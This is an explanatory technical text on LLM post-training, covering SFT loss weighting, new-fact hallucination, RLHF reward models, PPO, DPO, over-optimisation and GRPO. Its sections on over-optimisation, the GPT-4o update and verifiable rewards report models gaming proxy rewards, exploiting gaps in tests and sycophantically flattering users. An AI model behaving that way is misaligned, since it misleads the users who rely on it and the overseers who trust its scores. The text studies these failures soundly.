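Developers can deliberately include a mistake and its correction in a demonstration, such as "Sydney. No, that is the largest city. The capital is Canberra." If every token has a weight of 1, the model learns to say "Sydney" first. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, avoid this with the mask. They sampled several solutions to each mathematics problem, then had a teacher model critique each one and revise the wrong ones. In training, a wrong first answer stays in the context with a weight of 0, while the critique and revision have a weight of 1, so the model practises correcting the error without being trained to make it.

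SFT alone on these demonstrations lowered the average score across eight benchmarks from 43.6 to 39.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 34.1 to 26.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one, but raised it from 24.7 to 29.2 for a Llama model. A first stage of reinforcement learning then lifted both Qwen models just above their scores before SFT. A second stage brought the larger Qwen model to 48.0, the smaller one to 39.8 and the Llama model to 34.3.

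The model can also write its own demonstrations. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and kept the roughly 140,000 that an automatic check marked correct. Ordinary SFT on these answers raised the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9 to 24.0 per cent, while SFT on 100,000 ready-made solutions from a public dataset raised it only to 18.0. This is probably because the model's own answers use wording to which it already gives high probability, so less of the gradient goes into style. However, this method provides no examples for questions the model never gets right, and it keeps bad arguments that happen to reach the right answer.

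The answers can also come from a stronger model. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, sampled 16 answers per question from a model they had already trained on the task with reinforcement learning, and kept the correct ones. With varied prompts, plain SFT on these answers matched reinforcement learning on their two puzzle games. However, *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that training small models on solutions with high reward scores made them worse at mathematics, and that changing the loss didn't remove the harm.

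### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning averages over responses that the model generates, and SFT averages over responses that somebody supplied. Wu and colleagues convert the second kind of average into the first. For one prompt with the demonstration *y\**, SFT moves the parameters along the gradient of log *p(y\*)*. This can be written as a sum over all possible responses in which only *y\** counts. Multiplying and dividing each term by the model's probability for that response then gives

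$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot \frac{1}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\cdot \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and each response has an extra weight of 1/*p*. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for SFT's poor generalisation. They argue that when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, the weight becomes very large, which makes the gradient excessive and training unstable.

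The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the claim about excessive gradients. Suppose the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.001. A program that sampled responses would produce the demonstration about once in 1,000 tries and would then multiply its gradient by 1,000. The weight would average 1 across all tries, but an estimate from a small sample would be very noisy. SFT instead takes the demonstration straight from the dataset and gives it a weight of 1 every time, and the gradient on each logit stays between −1 and 1 however unlikely the token is.

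Wu and colleagues also derive the factor 1/*p* a second way, by writing the gradient of log *p* as the gradient of *p* divided by *p*. But the derivative of *p* with respect to the token's own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing by *p* leaves 1 − *p*. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise distinguishes the reinforcement-learning form, which has the 1/*p* weight, from the actual SFT loss, which does not. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the reinforcement-learning reading "serves solely as a theoretical lens".

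SFT pushes at nearly full strength on tokens that the model would almost never generate, while a model learning from its own rollouts would rarely come across them. That push is what the developers want when the token is unlikely because the model has a fact wrong, but it is mostly wasted when the demonstrator merely phrases things differently.

### Weighting each token by its probability

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by *p*, the model's current probability for that token. The gradient computation treats this multiplier as a constant, so the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit changes from −(1 − *p*) to −*p*(1 − *p*).

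| Probability of the demonstrated token | Gradient on its logit, SFT | Gradient on its logit, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.0099 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |

DFT gives the same small push to a token the model considers almost impossible as to one it considers almost certain, and the largest push to tokens with a probability near 0.5. This gradient comes from maximising the token's probability instead of its logarithm.

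Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 answers per question. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
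| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

Ordinary SFT lowered scores on some of the harder tests, while DFT raised them. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger Qwen model scored 6.7 per cent before fine-tuning, 2.5 after SFT and 8.6 after DFT. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 per cent before fine-tuning, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DFT on its own correct answers brought its mathematics average to 35.4 per cent, compared with 24.0 for ordinary SFT on such answers.

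These gains are large, but they don't confirm the theory behind them. The rewriting applies to whole responses, so it implies weighting each response's loss by the probability of the full response. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the full answer has a probability of about 4 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, and multiplying the loss by that leaves almost nothing to train on. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.8 per cent, about the same as before fine-tuning. A rescaled version that avoids the tiny numbers scored only 17.2 per cent. The gains came from the token-level weights, which Wu and colleagues introduced for numerical stability.

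A simpler explanation is that the unlikely tokens in these solutions are mostly noise. After DFT, the tokens in the lowest probability range were largely words such as "the" and "let", and punctuation. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this more directly by keeping the ordinary loss and dropping every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this gave an average of 38.2 per cent, against 22.7 for SFT on all tokens and 36.5 for maximising the probability, which has the same gradient as DFT. A cut-off that involves no reinforcement learning theory did as well as the remedy. (Theory does offer DFT something. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that it optimises a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective than SFT does whenever the model's probabilities vary across the demonstrations.)

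### When the needed token is an unlikely one

Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 and "Canberra" 0.01. The model has the most to learn from a demonstration in this case, but DFT makes the gradient on "Canberra" 100 times smaller than SFT does. If training adjusted these two logits directly in small steps, DFT would take about 19 times as many steps as SFT to raise "Canberra" to 0.5.

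Wu and colleagues found this weakness themselves. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. They conclude that DFT reinforces outputs the model already gives high probability, and expect it to work poorly on hard examples and thinly covered subjects too.

Li and colleagues generalised this by comparing the two losses in domains with different starting probabilities. They reproduced the gains in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning. In medicine, where the average was about 0.5, the losses performed similarly, with LLaMA-3.1-8B scoring 47.2 per cent after SFT and 45.9 after the alternative. The starting probability was only about 0.01 for puzzles in which the model has to read words drawn in large letters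 made of keyboard characters. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 per cent of these after SFT and none after the alternative, which also left its answers less similar to the right ones than before training. SFT also did better on instructions in languages with little training text. On general instruction data, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with SFT and the 14-billion one with the alternative, which fits the pattern if larger models start with better predictions.

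Other comparisons are less favourable to DFT, and the reasons are less clear. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) got poor results with it and suggests that it may help only in particular domains. In *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026), DFT mostly scored the same as plain SFT or lower. That paper also objects to testing different losses at one learning rate, which sets the size of each step, because weighting the loss changes the step size too. This matters less for AdamW, the training algorithm Wu and colleagues used, because it largely cancels a uniform factor. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found, on synthetic tasks, that DFT can beat SFT when the examples are too hard for the amount of data available, but has trouble fitting very complex data.

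The weights also create a feedback loop because they come from the model being trained. A token that becomes more likely gets more weight, which makes it more likely still. *PriFT* (2026) observed this loop pushing favoured tokens close to certainty while unlikely ones stayed suppressed, and recommends taking the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model instead. That would stop the loop, but a fact that the pretrained model gets wrong would keep its small weight throughout training. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) proposes another selective weighting, which beat both SFT and DFT at all five learning rates tested. The best way to weight tokens is still an open question, but the evidence so far favours choosing the weighting by how well the model already predicts the demonstrations.

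### Facts the model did not know

Ordinary SFT does strongly raise the probability of unlikely tokens in its training examples, so it can teach new facts. Researchers long suspected that a model trained to state facts it had no basis for might learn to state things without a basis in general. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first careful test of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2 and short factual questions, with no reference text. They asked the model each question under several different prompts and sorted the facts into four groups, from those it reliably got right to those it never did. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data.

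The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fitted the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its tendency to give wrong answers to other questions rose linearly. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had fitted the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples also helped, as did changing their answers to "I don't know".

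This result came from one model, since superseded, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. With 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts in the training data, the smallest model's accuracy on other previously known facts first rose to 93 per cent as it picked up the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the data contained only known facts.

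The harm seems to come from new names resembling real ones, rather than from the suspected cause. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the names and 2.1 for the codes, with partly scrambled names in between. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the names and no more than 4 for the codes. The codes should have done as much harm as the names if SFT were teaching the model to answer regardless of what it knows, or if the model were running out of capacity.

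Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. The update that links "Bergadena" to Greece also changes parameters that produce the answer for Milan, shifting that answer toward Greece in proportion to how similar the model's representations of the two names are. This explanation fits their data well, but they count only errors on questions the model used to answer correctly. A learned habit of guessing could still contribute to made-up answers about things the model never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also found harm on unrelated question sets, especially when all the training data about one type of fact was new, and interference between similar names doesn't obviously account for that.

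*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevents forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues had more success by adding a penalty when the model's output probabilities moved away from those of a snapshot taken early in fine-tuning. The loss of old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. When they instead updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions, the model kept the old facts and learned the question format, but it learned just 1 per cent of the new facts. Both methods also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with plain SFT, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. Beyond facts, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that SFT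 at high learning rates also erodes earlier abilities.

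## What does RLHF learn from a human preference?

A rater reads the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and two answers. Answer A is "It's Canberra, which has been the capital since 1788. Great question!" Answer B is "Canberra." The rater picks A. In RLHF, the training program receives only that choice from the rater.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the chance of the rater picking A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

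$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is softmax with two candidates, and σ is the logistic function. The scores come from the reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. When the rater chooses A, the loss is −log σ(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. Its derivative is −(1 − σ) with respect to A's score and +(1 − σ) with respect to B's, so each update pushes A's score up and B's down, and the push is stronger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

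| A's lead before the update | Predicted chance of picking A | Loss | Size of the gradient on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the updates balance when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If everyone prefers A, the gap keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

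### What the comparison leaves out

Suppose the reward model were just a weighted sum of features, such as length, compliments and false dates. The update to each weight would then be proportional to

$$(1 - \sigma)\,\bigl(f_i(A) - f_i(B)\bigr)$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of feature *i* in an answer. Answer A is longer than B, contains a compliment and has a false date (Canberra was founded in the twentieth century). The rater may have liked only the compliment, but the update raises all three weights, including the one on false dates. Other comparisons have to undo the damage, and they can do so only if the features come apart in them and the rater notices the error.

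If B had contained the same false date, the difference would be zero and the reward model would learn nothing about false dates from the comparison. A real reward model is a deep network without such tidy features, but the same limit applies. A fault gives the rater no reason to prefer either answer if both answers share it or the rater misses it.

The label also omits the strength of the preference. A rater who slightly prefers a friendlier tone and a rater who rejects a lethal dose both record "A over B". Annotators often report how strong a preference is, but Lambert writes that the most common practice is to reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". For Llama 2, Meta kept some of this information by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss. If the chosen answer had a rating of 5 and the rejected one a 2, the margin could be 3. If the reward model then scored the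 chosen answer 2 points higher, the gradient would be 0.73 instead of 0.12. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. For InstructGPT, its 2022 model, OpenAI got more comparisons from each prompt by having raters rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset separately, so OpenAI grouped all the pairs from a prompt into one update.

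A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the predicted choice unchanged. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model under the usual objective.

RLHF assumes that a single number can represent what people want. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) list this as one of two assumptions the method depends on. The other is that a neural network can approximate that number. They argue that the second assumption often fails in practice, because the feedback covers a tiny part of the possible responses and the reward model gives inaccurate scores to responses unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language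 model toward such responses.

### From one score to every token

Once the reward model is trained, developers usually freeze it and let it grade the language model's rollouts. The standard objective has two parts:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for a response to π<sub>ref</sub>'s, averaged over π's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a few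 high-scoring answers.

PPO, the original algorithm for this training, applies the penalty to each token. If the model generates a token with probability 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, the penalty is β times log 2, or about 0.07 when β is 0.1. The reward model's score is added only once, at the end of the response.

PPO spreads that score across the tokens using its extra network, the value function, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The change in this prediction after a token is added, plus any reward for that token, measures whether the token went better or worse than expected. Suppose the model writes "The capital is Sydney." and the reward model gives it −1. The value function predicted 0.4 until "Sydney" appeared, then −0.9. Ignoring the KL penalties, "Sydney" gets −1.3 and the full stop gets −0.1, because the final score of −1 was slightly worse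 than the last prediction of −0.9.

Those single-step figures are only as accurate as the value function, which is inaccurate early in training. PPO therefore usually adds later surprises to each token's advantage, multiplying each surprise by a factor λ once for each token of distance. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for λ.

| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
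| The | 0.4 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.40 |
| capital | 0.4 | 0 | −1.26 | −1.40 |
| is | 0.4 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.40 |
| Sydney | 0.4 | −1.30 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| . | −0.9 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At the usual setting, the harmless words before "Sydney" get almost as much blame as "Sydney" does. The blame halves about every 14 tokens going back from "Sydney", so it distinguishes between paragraphs much better than between neighbouring words. This matters less over many rollouts, because other responses that begin "The capital is" continue with "Canberra" and make those same words more likely. But the value function learns from the same final scores, so it can find where in a response the expected score dropped but can't add information about quality that those scores lack. Several later algorithms drop the value function and compare responses to the same prompt instead.

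PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Each token's update depends on the ratio between its probability now and its probability when the model generated the rollout. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token that has a positive advantage and starts at a probability of 0.30 is no longer pushed up once it passes 0.36. If its advantage is negative, it is no longer pushed down once it falls below 0.24. This clipping works within a batch, while the KL penalty limits the total drift over the whole run. According to Lambert, many developers take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then still 1 when the step is computed, so the clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty limits the model's movement instead.

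### Where the penalised objective leads

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what RLHF would do if the optimisation worked perfectly. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so *r(y)* − β log(π(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

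$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

If two answers have reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the less likely one has a reward 2 higher, then with β at 1 its weight becomes 0.1 × *e*² = 0.74, against 0.9 for the other. After rescaling, its probability is 0.45, so it is still the less likely answer despite its higher reward. Its probability would be 0.86 with β at 0.5 and almost 1 with β at 0.1.

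An answer that starts at probability zero stays there, whatever its reward. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but an answer with a reference probability of one in a trillion needs a lead of nearly 28 at β = 1 to draw level with a near-certain rival. A model that learns from its own rollouts would also have to generate the answer before anything could reward it. (Updates to shared parameters can raise the probability of answers that never came up, so real training is less strictly tied to its samples than this suggests.)

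The formula also describes how strongly raters' preferences affect the model. A lead of 2 corresponds to raters choosing one answer 88 per cent of the time, or odds of 7.4 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the answer's odds by the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, where the penalty is weaker, it multiplies them by the raters' odds to the tenth power. If 55 per cent of raters prefer answers that open with a compliment, their odds are only 1.22 to 1, but the tenth power of that is 7.4. A model that opened with a compliment half the time before training will do so 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

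### DPO: the same comparison without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can be read backwards. If the best model for a given reward is the reference model reweighted by that reward, then any model can be treated as the best one for some reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The sum over all possible responses in *Z* is far too large to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and *Z* cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the language model itself, which needs no separate reward model and no rollouts during training. This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected one *y<sub>l</sub>*, its gradient is

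$$-\beta\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\bigr]$$

where each *r̂* is β times the log-ratio between the model and the reference. The weight in front is again one minus the predicted chance of the rater's choice, and the bracket puts DPO into the common form, with a positive weight on the tokens of the preferred response and a negative one on those of the rejected response.

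Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so both *r̂* are zero and the weight is 0.5 (times β). If β is 0.1 and the preferred response becomes ten times more likely while the rejected one becomes ten times less likely, the implied lead is only 0.46 and the weight is still 0.39. For the weight to fall to 0.12, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow about 485 million-fold from its starting value. Over 200 tokens, a rise of about 10 per cent in each token's probability is enough to produce that growth. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weighting term could make the model degenerate, which they take as evidence that the term matters. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO at summarisation, simple dialogue and controlling the sentiment of a text.

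DPO lacks any information that the comparison left out. If both responses open with the same words, those words cancel exactly in the loss. After the first difference, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response, including those in a false date. Basic DPO is also off-policy, meaning it trains on pairs from a fixed dataset, so the current model's new mistakes are never judged.

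### Over-optimisation

If the reward model is only roughly right, pushing its score higher should eventually stop improving the responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and then trained a GPT-3 model to score higher on the proxies. Throughout, they could check how the gold model scored the GPT-3 model's responses.

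The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Best-of-*n* means sampling *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, which applies pressure without any training. To see the shape, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at *d* = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 150 samples. It is back where it started at a KL divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* curve on samples of up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the result for 60,000, which is better support than most fitted curves ever get.

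Larger proxies and more labels both delayed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. A larger language model gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it limited how far the model moved but didn't make it any better at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

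Part of the shortfall is noise. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent random error of the same variance, selecting for a high proxy score selects equally for quality and error, so true quality rises on average by only half a point for each point of proxy score. Under these assumptions, the true score would rise more slowly but wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring responses unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen models trained this way write very long answers where a short one was preferable.

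These results are from models that are now several generations old, but over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the objective did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

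More recent work connects the safe amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the task as picking the best of many responses whose true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, using *M* comparisons and a KL budget *K*. If a fraction *p* of all responses are possible answers to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

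$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Under the first limit, a model that stays close to its starting point can't improve much. The second arises because a response that appears in no comparison can only be assumed to be average, so the best available choice is the best of those compared. Once *K* passes the logarithm of the effective number of comparisons, a larger budget can't raise the ceiling and only adds risk. Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises slowly as comparisons are added. Even if every response could serve every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 37 per cent.

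In this theory, the true score levels off but doesn't have to fall. A proxy that always gave the expected true score, given the comparisons, would not overestimate it on average. So the decline that Gao and colleagues saw must come from reward models wrongly scoring outputs they weren't trained on, and better reward models could in principle remove it. The labels can also differ from what people actually want. Better reward models could not fix this problem, which Gao and colleagues explicitly left out of their experiment.

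### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users and agrees with them whether or not they are right. If people tend to choose agreeable answers, even a perfectly accurate reward model will learn to score agreement highly. Training will then amplify it, as it did when the compliment went from 50 to 88 per cent.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks.

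According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" and too little to how their preferences develop over time. A thumbs-up is an even narrower signal than a rater's comparison. It records how an answer felt when the user read it, and that user has a stake in being right and often can't check the answer. If someone gives a thumbs-up to encouragement for a bad business plan and regrets the plan six months later, the training program gets no record of the regret.

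This is a company's explanation of one failure, and it includes no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up data, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour the feedback caused. The explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. It also undermines the idea that more human feedback is the natural remedy, since the feedback here came from the people the model was meant to please.

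OpenAI's planned fixes included changing its core training techniques and its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) to steer the model away from sycophancy. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) called the problem industry-wide. They thought targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would need more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

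### Karpathy's objection, and graders with instructions

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in an August 2024 post that Willison (2024) quotes at length. He argued that it gives high scores to the kinds of answer that raters seem to like, which may not solve the problem, and that a model soon learns to game it if training runs for long. Winning is an objective reward in Go, and Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He concluded that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale.

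The warning about gaming agrees with the curves from 2022. The claim about looks is partly right, but too strong if it means that the reward model learns nothing else. Raters notice many wrong answers, so "Sydney" will lose most of its comparisons to "Canberra". How much else the reward model learns depends on how well raters can judge the answers, which gets worse as the questions get harder. Translated code, one of the four examples, no longer needs a judge because a program can run tests on it and developers can train on the results directly, but the summary and the joke still do.

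One way to address this is to give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response, sometimes with points for each. The judge checks the criteria one at a time. For the question about Australia, the criteria could be that the answer names Canberra, contains no false statements, is short enough and avoids flattery. The answer with the date of 1788 and the compliment then loses two points, even if a hurried rater would have liked it best.

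Rubrics also give an absolute grade, so a fault that two responses share can lower both scores. But reinforcement learning subtracts a baseline, which limits the benefit. If four rollouts each meet three of four criteria and all contain the false date, they all score 0.75, and every advantage measured against their average is zero. If one of them leaves the date out and scores 1, its advantage is +0.19 and the others get −0.06. So a rubric can train a fault away only if the model sometimes avoids it. The rubric also covers only the faults that its writer thought of, and the grader has to be able to detect them, which it can't do here if it wrongly accepts 1788 as the year Canberra was founded.

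The grader is often another language model, because human time is expensive. In the simplest version, developers give it a prompt, two responses and instructions, and ask which response is better. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, a test for chat models. Under them, the grader should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the responses' length and order and the assistants' names. Many developers now use such verdicts to create preference data. Unlike a rater's taste, the criteria are written down, but the verdict is still A, B or a tie, so it leaves out most of the same information as a human choice. Lambert also notes that these graders tend to do worse than ordinary reward models on tests of how well they judge responses.

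The great advantage of preference labels is their volume, and experiments by Aouad and colleagues suggest how much volume helps. They had an openly available 70-billion-parameter reward model label 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 varied prompts. They then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on growing shares of these labels, and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score (the large model's score) that each proxy could reach kept improving as the number of labels, *M*, increased. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57.1 per cent. Plain log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the data for this proxy can't distinguish between the two logarithmic curves. When the researchers added noise that changed 33.6 per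 cent of the labels, the trend remained, with a slightly looser fit.

So a cheap, inconsistent grader can still be useful as long as its errors are random, because random errors average out. But a grader that rates flattery or false dates highly will do so in all 300,000 comparisons, and the proxy will learn that bias more accurately with every label. The gold score can't reveal the bias, because the same model supplied the labels and judged the result. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with models trained on the reward, to future work.

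## What changes when the reward is a checked answer?

Where a program can check the answer, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) without a reward model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup. In mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. In programming, the reward is 1 if the code passes a set of unit tests, which run it on cases with known results. Developers sometimes add a reward for separating the answer from the reasoning.

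A check like this isn't a trained network, so it doesn't become less accurate when the model starts writing unfamiliar responses. That removes the main cause of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, and some recipes drop the KL penalty. A model can still exploit gaps in a set of tests, and the check covers only the end of the response.

### Eight attempts at one problem

The most common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Instead of a value function, it uses a group of rollouts for the same prompt as the baseline:

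$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of rollout *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of the rewards. (In practice the program adds a tiny constant to σ<sub>r</sub> so that it never divides by zero.)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

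| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

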